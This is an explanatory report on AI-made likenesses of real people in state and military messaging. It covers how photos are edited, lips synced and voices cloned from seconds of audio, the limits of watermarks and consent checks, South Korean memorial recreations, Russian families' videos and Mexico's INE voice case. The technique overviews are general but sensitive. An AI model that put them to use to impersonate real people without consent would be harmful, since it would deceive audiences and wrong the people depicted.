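# Synthetic Likenesses of Real People in State and Military Messaging

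## What a synthetic likeness is and what changes when a state uses one

A synthetic likeness is an image, video or voice recording, made or altered with AI, that a viewer or listener would take to be a particular real person. The person may be alive or dead, famous or unknown, willing or not. Film studios, advertisers and fraudsters make them, and so do governments and armed forces, which have used them to honour the dead, address voters, mock opponents and win support in wartime. A synthetic endorsement is a synthetic likeness that expresses support the real person never gave for a government, leader, war or policy.

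The four main techniques for making a synthetic likeness are editing a photograph, lip-syncing old footage to new audio, cloning a voice, and building an avatar. They differ mostly in what the maker needs to start, which is now very little for all four.

### Four techniques

A user can edit a photograph by uploading it to an image model and typing a one-sentence instruction. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the basic operations, including adding or removing an object, replacing the background, retouching a portrait and changing a person's pose or action. Many of these models use diffusion. They learn to predict the random noise added to training images. To produce a picture, they start from noise and remove it step by step, guided by the user's instruction and the original photograph.

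Because the model redraws the picture, it can also change details that the user never mentioned. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) tested six models on about a thousand photographs of celebrities, with four edits in a row to hair, hats, glasses and head position. Most models kept more than 70% of the person's facial identity, as scored by a face-recognition program. But the models also made about 25 unrequested changes for every 100 instructions, and made more of them on the faces of men and of older people. The study left out facial expressions, which are hard to score, so it has no figure for putting tears or a smile on a calm face, an edit with obvious political uses.

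Lip-syncing needs a video of the person and a new soundtrack. *From Inpainting to Editing* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the program must alter the parts of the face that move in speech and leave the identity, the head movements and the rest of the scene unchanged. Older programs blank out the mouth in every frame and repaint it to fit the new audio. This removes details such as a hand passing in front of the chin or a moving shadow, which the program then has to guess, so the face can drift from the original. He, Zhang and colleagues used an older type of program only to make pairs of clips that differ only in the lips, as training material. They then trained a second model on the pairs to edit the whole video with nothing blanked out. *VidDub* (2026) does the same task in two passes through the model. Everything around the mouth in such a video is real, so a sceptic who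 compares the room, the uniform and the gestures with authentic footage will find that they match.

Cloning a voice takes a recording of the person, and Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, lay out the usual steps:

1. A speaker encoder reduces the recording to a list of numbers that characterises the voice.
2. An acoustic model combines those numbers with a typed text and works out what the sentence should sound like in that voice.
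3. A vocoder turns the result into audio.

Sun and colleagues distinguish cloning from voice conversion, in which a performer speaks the words and the program changes only whose voice the listener hears. The performer still supplies the timing and feeling.

A voice can be cloned from a short recording. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used about four minutes of audio per speaker. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, cloned the voices of 100 public figures from clips that averaged about 12 seconds. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that needs three seconds of audio and can produce speech in ten languages. Its developers have released it for anyone to download.

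In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners took a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time and recognised an AI voice as AI only about 60% of the time. Tang and Groh's listeners judged a clone and the original to be the same person in 59% of responses, compared with 69% for two genuine recordings of one person and 26% for recordings of two different people. Matching unfamiliar voices is hard, and in almost four fifths of the trials the listener could not correctly name the speaker. A government's audience usually gets a name and a face along with the voice, which probably makes a clone more persuasive than it was in the laboratory.

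An avatar is a reusable video figure that speaks any script a customer types. Synthesia, a large supplier, makes one from either a single photograph or one continuous take of one to five minutes, according to its instructions, *Create an Avatar*. Avatars made from a photograph take their lip movements and expressions from the speech and have neutral body language, while those made from video repeat the person's own gestures. HeyGen, a competitor, asks for a photograph to supply the person's appearance and a 15-second video from which its model learns how they move. Both companies also offer to clone the person's voice.

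These suppliers check consent at the start. Synthesia requires the person to record a video statement live rather than upload one. Microsoft compares the face in its consent recording with the face in the training footage. It is hard to put an unwilling person through such a check, and a dead person cannot pass one. But the statement covers the making of the avatar, and what the avatar says afterwards depends on who controls the account. At Synthesia, a company can ask a colleague or an actor to create an avatar on the company's account. If that person later opens an account under the same email address, Synthesia transfers the avatar to them and the company loses access. Someone who runs a downloaded voice model on their own computer does not have to pass a consent check.

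### Real people and invented ones

The same tools can produce a person who does not exist. Lavan and colleagues tested 40 voices that a commercial program invented from settings for sex, age and accent, alongside clones of 40 real speakers. Clones could sound as real as human recordings. Listeners rated both the clones and the invented voices as more dominant than human ones, and some of the AI voices as more trustworthy, so a ministry that wants a confident-sounding spokesman does not need to use a real person.

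Whether an item is a synthetic likeness depends on whom the viewer would take it to be. An invented soldier who praises army life may well deceive the audience, since no such soldier served, but he has no real person's face, so there is nobody to ask for permission and nobody with a personal claim afterwards. If an actor's face appears under a made-up name, people who know her could still recognise her, and she could be harmed as a result.

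### Watermarks and labels

The simplest way to disclose the use of AI is a caption or an on-screen notice, but it is lost when somebody crops it out or reposts the item without it. Two technical methods put the information into the file.

Metadata is a record, attached to a file, of how a tool made or changed it. Many companies follow the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, and call the record Content Credentials. The record can be detailed, but OpenAI warns users that platforms, editing tools and file conversions sometimes remove it.

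A watermark is embedded in the picture or sound itself. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe the one Google uses. After an image model finishes a picture, a second program, the encoder, makes slight changes that people do not notice. A matching decoder later looks for the pattern and gives a score, which the system compares with the scores of images known to have or lack the mark. The detector can abstain when the evidence is weak. Google's researchers tested a version made for outside partners on 10,000 photographs and 30 common alterations, such as compression. With the threshold set to allow about one false alarm per thousand unmarked images, the decoder found the mark 99.98% of the time. Under the harshest combinations of alterations, it found 98%. These results cover ordinary alterations, and Gowal and colleagues concede that perfect security is impossible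 against people who set out to remove or forge a mark.

Until October 2026, only selected testers could use Google's dedicated detector. Kohli (2026) then announced a public one in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. It reads marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow, according to Simons (2026) in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*. OpenAI puts both metadata and a watermark on images, and has also watermarked audio since July 2026 (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026).

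A detector's result proves little by itself, whether positive or negative. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that a clean scan cannot prove a file is human-made, because tools outside the watermarking scheme don't add its watermark. A positive result from OpenAI's checker means, in the company's words, that one of its tools "likely processed" the content, which could be a wholly generated face or a genuine photograph with one altered detail. A watermark also doesn't show whether the person depicted consented.

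### Official, contracted and anonymous material

Attribution is the evidence that a particular state or military body made, ordered or published an item. The amount of evidence an observer needs depends on where the item came from.

Official material appears under the state's own name, on a ministry's website or a verified account. The state is responsible for what it publishes, even if nobody outside knows who made the picture. Contracted material comes from a company that a state body pays. It is also official if the state publishes it openly. If the company spreads it under other names, linking it to the state requires a contract, a payment record or an investigation. Anonymous material favours a state but has no established link to it. Its usefulness to a government is poor evidence that the government made it, because supporters and people who want clicks also make such material unasked.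 *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks AI videos for a living, thinks most of the fabricated clips about American immigration raids probably came from accounts farming engagement.

An item can change category. When an official account reposts a stranger's fake, the state has not made it, but it has published it.

### How a state differs from an advertiser

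In the United States, a company that puts a singer's cloned voice in a commercial without permission may violate the singer's right of publicity, which exists mostly under state law. *Is This Real?*, a September 2026 guide for businesses from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes this right as protection against unauthorised commercial use of a person's name, likeness or voice. A defence ministry that uses the same voice to appeal for recruits can argue that its use is not commercial because it is selling nothing. It may also have sovereign immunity, the rule that people can sue a government only where it has agreed to let them.

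Viewers may also treat governments and advertisers differently, and they have reason to. They expect an advertisement to flatter the product. The media-literacy researcher Michael Spikes told Huamani that a government has a responsibility to give accurate information, and he thinks that manipulated posts erode the trust that rests on it. Ramesh Srinivasan of UCLA adds that official use gives other people in powerful positions permission to share unlabelled fakes. These are informed opinions, not measurements, but even a small effect would matter because people act on what officials publish about arrests, elections and wars, often with no other source.

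Taxpayers fund a state's message whether or not they agree with it, and the person depicted may be one of them. A customer who dislikes a brand's advertising, by contrast, can shop elsewhere. Public spending can also leave a trail of budgets and contracts that investigators can use.

The largest difference when a state uses a likeness is its power over the person shown. An advertiser can refuse to hire an actor again, but a state can arrest, prosecute, conscript or deport people, and it pays their pensions. It may hold that power over the person whose face it alters, as when the White House posted an arrest photograph of the lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong that had been altered to show her crying. This power also complicates consent, because a widow who lives on a military pension may not feel free to refuse the ministry that pays it.

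### Five questions

In an invented case, a coast guard posts a short recruitment video on its official account. The video shows Marta Lind, a retired rescue pilot, standing on a pier and urging young people to enlist. Lind never said this. A firm hired by the coast guard took footage from a boating-safety film she had made ten years earlier, cloned her voice from the soundtrack, and lip-synced the footage to a new script. The caption gives her name and does not mention AI.

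1. Whose likeness is it? It is Lind's face and voice, and she is alive and easy to identify. Had the firm invented a pilot, the next question would not arise.
2. Who agreed, and to what? Lind agreed to appear in a film about boating safety. She did not agree to recruit anyone, and the coast guard's possession of the footage does not change that.
3. Were the words or the scene real? The pier is real and the speech is not. If the firm had used the cloned voice to read out a letter that Lind once wrote, the words would be hers and only the sound of them synthetic.
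4. Did the publisher tell the audience? No. The voice tool may have left a watermark, which would let a suspicious viewer find out, but most viewers will not run a scan.
5. What remedy did the person have? Lind can ask the coast guard to delete the video, complain to a regulator if one has authority over the coast guard, or sue. The firm may be easier to sue than the agency that hired it. Deletion will not reach the copies that other people have already saved and posted.

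## South Korea's recreations of fallen servicemen and national heroes

In July 2023 the media arm of South Korea's defence ministry showed a mother talking with an AI version of her dead son, Major Park In-cheol. He was a fighter pilot who died at 27 in a KF-16 training accident over the Yellow Sea in July 2007. This was the ministry's first AI recreation of a fallen serviceman, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Mom, Don't Worry"... Reunion with Pilot Who Died*. Other South Korean public bodies have since made synthetic likenesses of marines, independence leaders and men held prisoner in North Korea. The people shown could not consent, so only their relatives could have done so for them.

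### Park In-cheol and his mother

Park's father, also a fighter pilot, had died in 1984 flying an F-4E in a military exercise. The two men are buried side by side in the national cemetery in Seoul. Park's mother, Lee Joon-shin, said that some years earlier she had watched a television documentary that recreated dead relatives in virtual reality, and had wished she could see her son that way. The newspaper does not report whether she approached the ministry with the idea or the programme's makers approached her.

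In the programme, her son appears on a monitor in front of her. She tells him she has missed him and asks how it was to meet his father. He replies that he is happy and that the two of them have talked about many things he could not say before. He says he now understands why she used to worry about whether he was eating properly, and he tells her not to skip meals herself or be sad because of him. When she says she wants to meet him again, he tells her to look at the western sky, where he will be waving.

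Dio Studio, a start-up that fits virtual faces onto real video footage, made the likeness in about a month. Its chief executive, Oh Jeuk, said in The Asia Business Daily's *Diovistudio Facilitates Reunion Between Fallen Pilot and Mother* that an ordinary deepfake would not be good enough, so the studio drew the face with its own editing software, as it had for a dead pop singer. Oh described only the face, and the newspaper's two articles do not explain how the studio produced the voice, which photographs or recordings it used, or who wrote the lines. The answers fit Lee's questions so well that somebody probably prepared both sides of the conversation or had a performer reply using the synthetic face.

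It would be useful to know who the writer was. The remark about meals sounds like a family memory, and Lee may have supplied it. Much of the rest is about an afterlife, which neither she nor the ministry knew anything about.

None of the reported lines praises the air force or asks anyone to enlist, so the video contains no explicit synthetic endorsement. But father and son both died in military training, and the defense ministry published a film in which the son is content and asks his mother not to grieve. The real son might well have said that, but he might also have wanted to talk about the accident.

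The Asia Business Daily reported that the scene touched the public deeply. It quoted no critics and gave no viewing figures.

### Real words, invented words and invented scenes

South Korean institutions have made recreations that repeat words from the historical record, recreations that have the person say new words, and recreations that show the person in events that never happened. Each type carries different risks.

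Kim Gu led Korea's government in exile during Japanese rule. In November 2023, at a ceremony in Seoul for those who died for independence, a video likeness of him recited a memorial address that mourners had heard at a rally in 1945. The veterans ministry ran the project to interest young people in patriotism, and VIV Studios built the figure from pictures and historical materials from the Kim Gu Memorial Hall, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Restoration of Baekbeom Kim Gu as a 3D AI Digital Human*.

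Because the text is old, a historian can check the video's words against it, but the expressions and hand gestures are the studio's interpretation. VIV's chief executive said his team used them to try to convey Kim Gu's character. The ministry also chose which words he would speak and on what occasion. Still, Kim Gu was a public leader, and an address to the independence movement's dead fits what he stood for.

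When a recreated person's speech is invented, there is no original text to check it against. Major Kim Do-hyun of the Black Eagles, the air force's display team, died at an airshow on Children's Day, 5 May 2006, after staying in his failing jet to steer it away from about 1,300 spectators. On Memorial Day in June 2026, his likeness appeared on the scoreboard of a Seoul baseball stadium at an event that the Doosan Bears team held with Air Force Headquarters. Kim Woojong gives the script in *We are sorry we took away your Children's Day*. In it, the recreated major apologises for having taken the holiday away from the children, regrets that he never got to play catch, and says the Doosan Bears have given him an unforgettable gift.

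His son, an air force private, was about to throw the first pitch. The team had kept the video a surprise, and he wept. Then he took the microphone and thanked his father and others like him for choosing sacrifice over their own safety.

The team made this video, and Kim Woojong does not report that the air force saw the script or that anyone else in the family approved it. Whoever wrote the script had the major apologise for the accident in which he gave his life, and then thank a baseball club. The article, in its English translation, presents these lines as the major's heartfelt sincerity, so within days at most a news report was treating a script as his testimony.

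On 23 November 2010 North Korea fired about 170 shells at Yeonpyeong Island, killing two civilians and two marines, Sergeant Seo Jeong-woo and Lance Corporal Moon Gwang-uk. At the fifteenth-anniversary memorial, the Marine Corps showed AI videos of the two marines that it had made to comfort their families. The videos rely more on invented scenes than on invented speech. Seo attends his younger brother's wedding. Moon smiles at fellow marines, poses with his siblings, and finally lies asleep in his father's arms while his father strokes his hair.

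That last scene began as a real photograph. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Marines honor fallen soldiers with AI-generated videos* describes the original, in which Moon gazes indifferently into the distance like any teenager. His father said it dated from Moon's last leave, a month before the shelling. Nobody at the cemetery could have mistaken the wedding for a real event, since Seo had been dead for years. The embrace is easier to mistake for one because it shows two real people who were together at about that time. Someone who later finds the picture without a caption could reasonably take it for a record of the visit.

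In November 2024 the unification ministry used the same technique to depict living men. North Korea had detained three South Korean missionaries, Choi Chun-gil, Kim Jung-wook and Kim Kook-kie, in 2013 and 2014 on charges of spying. The ministry's video combined footage of press conferences they gave in custody with AI images of them celebrating an imagined release and return home. The ministry showed the video on its website, its social media accounts and large outdoor screens in Seoul the same month that the United Nations reviewed North Korea's human rights record, according to The Korea Times' *AI-created video featuring 3 S. Korean missionaries detained in N. Korea*.

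The fabricated half of that video is probably closer to what the men feel than the authentic half, because a prisoner cannot speak freely at his captors' press conference. The men very likely want to go home, but they may not want their faces in a government campaign while North Korea still holds them and can punish them for it. Choi's son had protested outside the North Korean embassy in Berlin, so at least one relative wanted publicity. The Korea Times does not report whether the ministry asked him or the other families about the video.

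Some invented scenes are too fanciful to mislead anybody. In August 2026 the education office of the city of Daejeon posted a 90-second video that places independence activists in a present-day school. Yu Gwansun, who died in a colonial prison as a teenager, wears a school uniform and smiles. Ahn Junggeun belongs to the archery club, and Kim Gu is the principal. The video drew over 200,000 views a day. An official who led the production said in The Asia Business Daily's *Yu Gwansun in School Uniform, Principal Kim Gu* that the office wanted the activists to feel familiar and had taken care not to damage their image. The final scene takes a small liberty by having them cheer for independence outside the education office's own building, a backdrop none of them chose.

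### The case for commemoration

The parents' reactions suggest that these videos are more than propaganda. Moon's father, who had not seen his son's smile in 15 years, said it felt as if his son was right next to him. Lee Joon-shin had wanted to see her son long before anyone offered to recreate him. Unlike a private video, a public ceremony also gives families national attention for a marine who died at 18 and whom few people outside his family and unit knew.

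Memorials have always involved some invention. A bust of the two Parks at the Air Force Academy represents pilot and aircraft as a single body, and no one objects that the men did not pose for it. *Korean War heroes' photos to be restored* (Kang, 2023) reported that the veterans ministry planned in 2023 to colourise photographs of more than 100 Korean War veterans, and restoring old pictures also involves guesswork. When the dead are recreated, the audience knows that the person has died, so the most basic deception is impossible.

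It is harder to say whether the videos help people grieve. *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026) cites reasons to think that AI versions of the dead can support a continuing bond and help people make sense of a loss, but its authors knew of no earlier study of people using one. The paper is about "generative ghosts", a term from Morris and Brubaker's *Generative Ghosts* (2024) for AI systems that represent a dead person and can produce new material.

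Some of the usual worries about simulating the dead apply less to a fixed film than to a simulation that can converse. Choung Wan, an emeritus law professor at Kyung Hee University, fears that conversation with a simulated person could trap a family in a fantasy. Yong Man Ro, an AI researcher, made a one-minute video of his late parents, watched it with his siblings and found that one viewing was enough. Both spoke to Hyung-Jin Kim (2026) for *AI "grief videos" turn mourning into a $390 service in South Korea*. A memorial video shown at a ceremony is much closer to Ro's video than to the conversations Choung fears.

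### What relatives can agree to

Technical progress has made relatives' consent more important. DeepBrain, which makes replicas of people, used to need about three hours of interview material, so the person usually had to be interviewed while alive. An executive says in eWeek's *AI Videos Let South Korean Families See Dead Relatives Again* that the company can now make a replica after the person has died.

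There is a good argument for letting the family decide. Relatives knew the person, they will suffer most if the result is bad, and it is hard to name anyone with a better claim. *Promising for patients or deeply disturbing?*, an article on the ethics of using deepfakes in psychotherapy, partly supports this view. It argues that the dead keep a moral interest in how others represent them, though the interests of the living may outweigh it. It says a therapist should not make a deepfake of someone who objected while alive, but may make one if nobody knows what the person wanted and the patient clearly benefits.

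By that test, Lee Joon-shin could certainly have had her conversation. But the justification is her benefit, and she would have benefited in the same way had the conversation been private. Broadcasting it also served the ministry, and the therapeutic argument doesn't justify the broadcast.

The main objection is that relatives do not know what the dead would have said. In one private South Korean case, an office worker named Lee Geon Hui paid the company Vaice for a video in which his late grandfather speaks to his father. The grandfather calls Lee's father "my most precious son" and apologises for having opposed his wish to become a hairstylist. Lee wrote the script, although his grandfather died before Lee was born. He told Hyung-Jin Kim that the words were what he himself had wanted to tell his father.

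The gift was kind, and it moved the father to tears, but it is not evidence of what the grandfather thought. He may have disapproved of hairdressing until he died. *The Sound of Grief* likewise distinguishes a birthday greeting that a grandfather really left on a niece's voicemail from a new message whose content a nephew or someone else has decided. Vaice's clients typically write the scripts themselves. When a ministry publishes a recreated message, the viewers are strangers who don't know whose sentiments they are hearing.

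Families also know some things about a relative better than others. Park's mother can say with confidence that he would have told her to eat. But he would have been in his forties by 2023, and she could only guess what he would have thought of the air force by then. Moon's father has even less to base a guess on, because his son died at 18.

Relatives also have opinions of their own. At the Yeonpyeong memorial, Moon's father said he hoped the event would remind people that North Korea was still watching for chances to strike. Seo's mother, Kim Oh-bok, has served on the veterans ministry's policy advisory committee, according to the author's note to her column *Remembering the 55 warriors in the Yellow Sea*. Both were entitled to do this, and there is no sign that anyone pressed them. The father gave his warning in his own name, and Korea JoongAng Daily reports no political lines for the recreated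 marines. If the Corps had given the same warning to his son's likeness, the father might gladly have agreed, but the audience would have heard a statement on national security from a teenager who never made it.

A likeness that speaks in the first person hides who wrote its words, and viewers tend to judge a dead soldier less harshly than a politician. A defender of such a video could answer that politicians speak for the dead all the time. At the 2026 Memorial Day ceremony, President Lee Jae Myung promised to build the Korea that "our fallen patriots and war heroes longed for", according to Herald Business. He cannot know what they all longed for, but his listeners can see that a president is talking and can discount the claim. The ceremony also included an alternative to speaking for the dead: the mother of Lee Jae-seok, an officer who had died, read out a letter to him that the audience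 knew she had written herself.

Family consent therefore seems necessary for all of these uses and sufficient for some. Relatives can reasonably permit the use of the dead person's face, family photographs and private words of affection. They cannot give the person's support for an army or a policy on their behalf, so a ministry that wants such support should look for something the person said or wrote. Where a close relative has not been consulted, as with the airman at the stadium, even permission to use the face, photographs and words of affection is in doubt.

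### Legal protection for the dead

Korean criminal law would offer little help to a family that objected to an official video. Recent disputes have concerned mockery by private individuals. In early 2026, a TikTok user posted AI videos ridiculing the independence activist Yu Gwansun, which would be difficult to prosecute, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI mockery of Korean independence activists hard to punish under current laws*. Article 308 of the Criminal Act punishes defamation of the dead with up to two years' imprisonment or a fine of up to five million won, but only if the offender alleges false facts, according to The Asia Business Daily. Legal experts think crude caricature does not meet that condition. The separate crime of insult does not cover the dead, Financial News (2026) reports.

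An admiring official video is an even less likely target. The stadium apology was false because Major Kim never made it, but it would be hard to argue that it damaged his reputation. Choung wants a law that forbids recreating anyone who objected before death and sets clear limits on commercial use. The ban would protect people who left instructions, but few of those who died in 2006, 2007 or 2010 would have thought to leave any.

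In March 2026 legislators proposed a bill to punish people who use generative AI to insult independence activists. They were responding in part to a fabricated video of Yu showing affection for the Japanese flag, The Asia Business Daily reports. That video and the Daejeon school film both put Yu in scenes she never lived, but only the flag video contradicts the evidence of her life, since she went to prison for protesting against Japanese rule. It is much harder to judge whether a recreation misrepresents a young pilot or marine who left no public record of his opinions.

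### Russian families' videos of dead soldiers

In Russia, families have taken up a similar practice on their own. Since mid-2025, AI videos of soldiers who are fighting or have died in Ukraine have become popular on social media, and relatives post most of them. *Russian families use AI to 'resurrect' loved ones killed in Ukraine* (Fokhtand and Kovtun, BBC News Russian, 2026) describes the usual video, in which a man in uniform embraces his family, then climbs a staircase into a blue sky, often among angels. Makers can also put a mocked-up farewell letter in the dead man's hands. An image or clip costs between 200 and 10,000 roubles, roughly £2 to £100. One maker, a serviceman's wife, earns about twice the average Russian wage.

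Customers report mixed results. A woman who had bought a picture of her late husband for his headstone said that of course it had not helped psychologically, yet she hung two others in her bedroom. A mother said it was an illusion to think technology could help her accept her son's death. Another woman thanked AI for the chance to be with her husband again. These accounts are too few to show whether the videos ease grief, but they show that a family may want one without believing that it heals anything.

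A Russian widow who orders a clip has consented to it, since she chose the maker and paid. But she knows no better than a Korean parent what the dead soldier would have said about the war. Nearly all the videos present him as a hero defending his country, whatever he thought of being there, and they usually leave out Ukraine and the destruction. Ukrainians who come across them are often appalled. One told the people posting them that they should be ashamed to celebrate men who had gone to kill Ukrainian children for money.

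Fokhtand and Kovtun report no evidence that the Russian state orders, funds or publishes these videos, though some repeat its language. One clip, by a blogger whose husband disappeared at the front, shows a billboard announcing the end of the "Special Military Operation", the Kremlin's term for the war. But families could have picked up that language anywhere, and the authorities have a reason to dislike the videos, since the state generally tries not to draw attention to soldiers' deaths. The BBC and the Russian outlet Mediazona have verified at least 225,000 such deaths.

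## Mexico's electoral institute and the voice of a dead actor

In 2025 Mexico's National Electoral Institute (INE), the autonomous public body that runs the country's elections, published a message in what listeners recognised as a dead actor's voice. The INE said it had not chosen him, whereas the Korean ministries and the Russian families knew whose likeness they were using.

### The video and the protest

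On 1 June 2025 Mexicans elected federal judges by popular vote for the first time. The electoral institute, INE, then posted a TikTok video thanking people for voting. Listeners recognised the narrator's voice as that of José "Pepe" Lavat, a dubbing actor who had died in 2018. According to the news agency AFP, Lavat narrated the Latin American version of *Dragon Ball Z* and was the Spanish voice of Robert De Niro and Al Pacino. Many voters had therefore probably heard him before. His widow, Gisela Casillas, told the newspaper El Universal that INE had not asked the family's permission.

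INE withdrew the video after complaints, but voice actors already had a wider grievance. In an 11 July article listed in the OECD's log of press coverage, *Mexican Voice Actors Protest AI Voice Cloning After Unauthorized Use by INE*, actors complain that platforms clone their voices without pay or credit. On Sunday 13 July, dozens of announcers and dubbing actors gathered at the Monument to the Revolution in Mexico City to demand rules against cloning a voice without consent. The next day, the press reported that President Claudia Sheinbaum would support them.

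They were also worried about losing work. Amazon's Prime Video had announced tests of AI-assisted dubbing that March. Mario Heras, who directs dubbing for video games, told AFP that AI could not yet make a line sound funny, broken or mistaken. INE's message was a short, friendly thank-you that needed none of that, and announcers can lose this kind of job to a menu of free voices.

The video only thanked people for voting, so "synthetic endorsement" would be too strong a term. But the election of judges was politically contentious, and having a familiar voice thank voters slightly helped the institution that had organised it.

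### Testing INE's defence

INE said that it had used a voice freely available on the platform and had not chosen Lavat's. Both statements may be true, since an employee could have picked a ready-made voice from a list without thinking of Lavat. But they do not establish whose voice it was. If somebody had built it from Lavat's recordings, INE published a clone of his voice without meaning to.

The OECD's machine-written summary presents the cloning as fact. Arizona State University's *Country Profile*, a case study by the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA based mainly on interviews with INE's experts, is more cautious. It describes an AI voiceover that "closely resembled" the voice of a recently deceased local musician, a mistaken description of Lavat.

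At least three explanations fit what listeners heard. The supplier may have cloned Lavat's voice from his recordings. It may have cloned the voice of a living narrator who sounds like him, and that man may have consented and been paid. Or it may have generated a voice that belongs to nobody and happens to resemble Lavat's.

The supplier's records would be the best evidence, because they should show which recordings it used, who spoke on them and what that person signed. Without them, an examiner could use software to score how closely the INE narration matches authentic recordings of Lavat. That score would mean little without scores for other Mexican narrators of similar age and style. If several of them matched the narration equally closely, the result would not show that the voice was Lavat's. Even an excellent match might come from a clone of a good imitator.

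Recognition by ear is weaker evidence, but it has some value here because Lavat's colleagues knew his voice far better than the listeners in Tang and Groh's experiment knew the voices they heard. Still, anyone who read that the voice was Lavat's before first playing the INE clip was primed to hear him. A fairer test would mix the clip with recordings of similar narrators and play them to people who know his work but have not heard of the dispute.

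The proof the family needs depends on its complaint. To show that somebody exploited Lavat's recordings, it needs the supplier's records or a very strong acoustic match. If the complaint is that INE made the public hear a dead man thanking voters, how the supplier built the voice matters much less, and recognition by people who knew him is the most direct evidence.

### What to check before using a ready-made voice

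An ordinary TikTok user can reasonably assume that the platform has the rights to the voices it offers, but INE has less excuse for doing so. Its *Acuerdo de la Junta General Ejecutiva del Instituto Nacional Electoral* (2025), a resolution of its executive board, lists certainty, legality and "maximum publicity" among the principles that bind INE, and an institution that certifies election results depends on people believing what it publishes.

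A public body should ask the supplier who recorded the original voice, whether that person is alive, and whether their consent covers government messages. The same question about consent applies to stock avatars. The body should also play the finished clip to a few people, preferably including someone who works in dubbing, and ask who it reminds them of. This takes minutes and would probably have revealed the resemblance to Lavat. It is also the only one of these checks that would work on a synthetic voice that isn't based on a particular person.

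If the supplier will not identify the speaker, the sensible course is to use another voice. INE's message was short enough that a staff member could have recorded it on a phone.

### The demand to treat the voice as biometric data

Lili Barba, president of the Mexican Association of Commercial Announcers and the voice of Daisy Duck, told AFP that the protesters wanted voices to count as biometric data so that not just anyone could steal them. Biometric data are measurements of a person's body or behaviour that can identify them, such as fingerprints.

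The demand responds to a gap in copyright that Buendía Romero (2026) describes in *Voces sin rostro*. Copyright does not protect a voice in itself. Dubbing actors have rights in their recorded performances and can object if someone copies one for an unauthorised purpose or alters it in a way that harms their reputation. But a clone can speak sentences that the actor never recorded, so the finished video may contain no copied performance. Buendía Romero also finds it unclear who owns a vocal clone. If a voice counted as biometric data, the protection would belong to the person, whether or not they were a performer, and would start when somebody collected the recordings.

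This would probably have done less for Lavat than Barba hoped. INE is subject to data protection law. Its board's resolution acknowledges that the 2025 statute on personal data held by public bodies covers autonomous institutions, and that people can ask such bodies to correct or delete their data. But if INE only picked a voice from a menu, it may never have held a recording of Lavat. The company that built the voice would have done most of the processing, and the statute is not aimed at companies. It is also uncertain how far rights designed for a living applicant help a widow. A constitutional reform in December 2024 also ordered the abolition of the national institute that had overseen data protection.

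### INE's internal rules

INE quickly adopted the internal protocol it had promised. In August 2025 it approved its *Guidelines and Principles for the Strategic Development and Regulated Use of Artificial Intelligence*, along with a work programme for 2025–2026. International IDEA reports that INE was the first government authority in Mexico to adopt such a policy and that the TikTok incident was "a key motivator". The Universidad de los Andes, which keeps an archive of Latin American AI rules, describes the guidelines as covering the development, adoption, validation and responsible use of AI inside the institute.

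International IDEA sets out how a department gets a new AI system approved:

1. The department decides whether to build the system or acquire one from outside.
2. It asks INE's technology governance group for a technical opinion and submits documents on how the system works, its risks, the data it needs and its compliance with INE's principles.
3. If the group's initial review is favourable, a committee led by the executive secretary makes a formal evaluation.

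Staff may use only approved tools, so nobody at INE should now be able to publish a voice from an app that the institute has not examined. However, the procedure approves tools as a whole, and the trouble in 2025 came from one voice inside a tool. An app with sound security and clear terms could pass all three steps and still offer a voice cloned from a dead actor. The reviewers could ask about this when they look at the system's data, but International IDEA mentions no rule requiring them to, and no check on whether a finished video resembles a real person.

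INE also began training its staff on the limits and legal risks of AI in January 2026. It followed this in June with a national campaign that used five infographics on subjects such as digital manipulation, human supervision and AI "hallucinations", according to Tribuna's *INE impulsa campaña para promover el uso ético, responsable y seguro* (2026).

In July 2026 INE was preparing separate rules for election campaigns. The electoral councillor Irene de la Cruz said they would require any content made with AI to be expressly identified, as Al Calor Político reported in *Alista INE lineamientos para transparentar uso de IA en campañas* (2026). Candidates could fairly expect INE to label its own videos the same way. Viewers of the 2025 video would have learned from such a label that the narrator was synthetic, but not that his resemblance to Lavat was deliberate.

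### The 2026 reform

Sheinbaum sent Congress a bill on performers' rights on 23 February 2026, according to the law firm FisherBroyles in *Mexico Advances Landmark Reforms to Federal Labor Law and Federal Copyright Law* (2026). The Cámara de Diputados' *Gaceta Parlamentaria* (2026) lists the culture committee's report for debate on 7 April. Congress completed the decree on 15 April. The government published it on 14 May, and it took effect the next day, nearly a year after the election INE's video was about.

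The final text, Diario Oficial de la Federación's *Decreto por el que se reforman y adicionan diversas disposiciones* (2026), amends two laws but does not classify the voice as biometric data. Under the new article 305 Bis of the labour law, a performer's employment contract must specify the conditions and pay for any use of their image or voice through AI. According to El Cronista, Ricardo Monreal, who leads the governing party's deputies, told colleagues that this would stop others from using performers' voices without consent and ensure that performers are paid. The contract requirement would not have helped Lavat's family, because INE never employed him.

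The changes to the copyright law matter more for a case like his. Article 87 now forbids anyone to use or publish a performer's image, including the voice, without express consent, and it covers AI output. Payment for one use implies consent only to the agreed purposes, so an announcer who sells a voice to an app has not necessarily agreed to let the state use it. Article 121 requires a prior written agreement to clone a voice, which should stop studios from treating old dubbing contracts as permission.

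Neither the consent rule nor its exceptions mention public bodies. On a plain reading, INE would need consent like anyone else and could not defend itself by saying that it had not chosen the performer. But article 87 exempts uses that neither mislead the public with a clone nor aim to replace the performer's professional work. INE could argue that it was not trying to replace Lavat and that nobody believed a dead man had recorded the message thanking voters. The family could answer that many listeners do not know he is dead, and that those who do might think he recorded it before he died.

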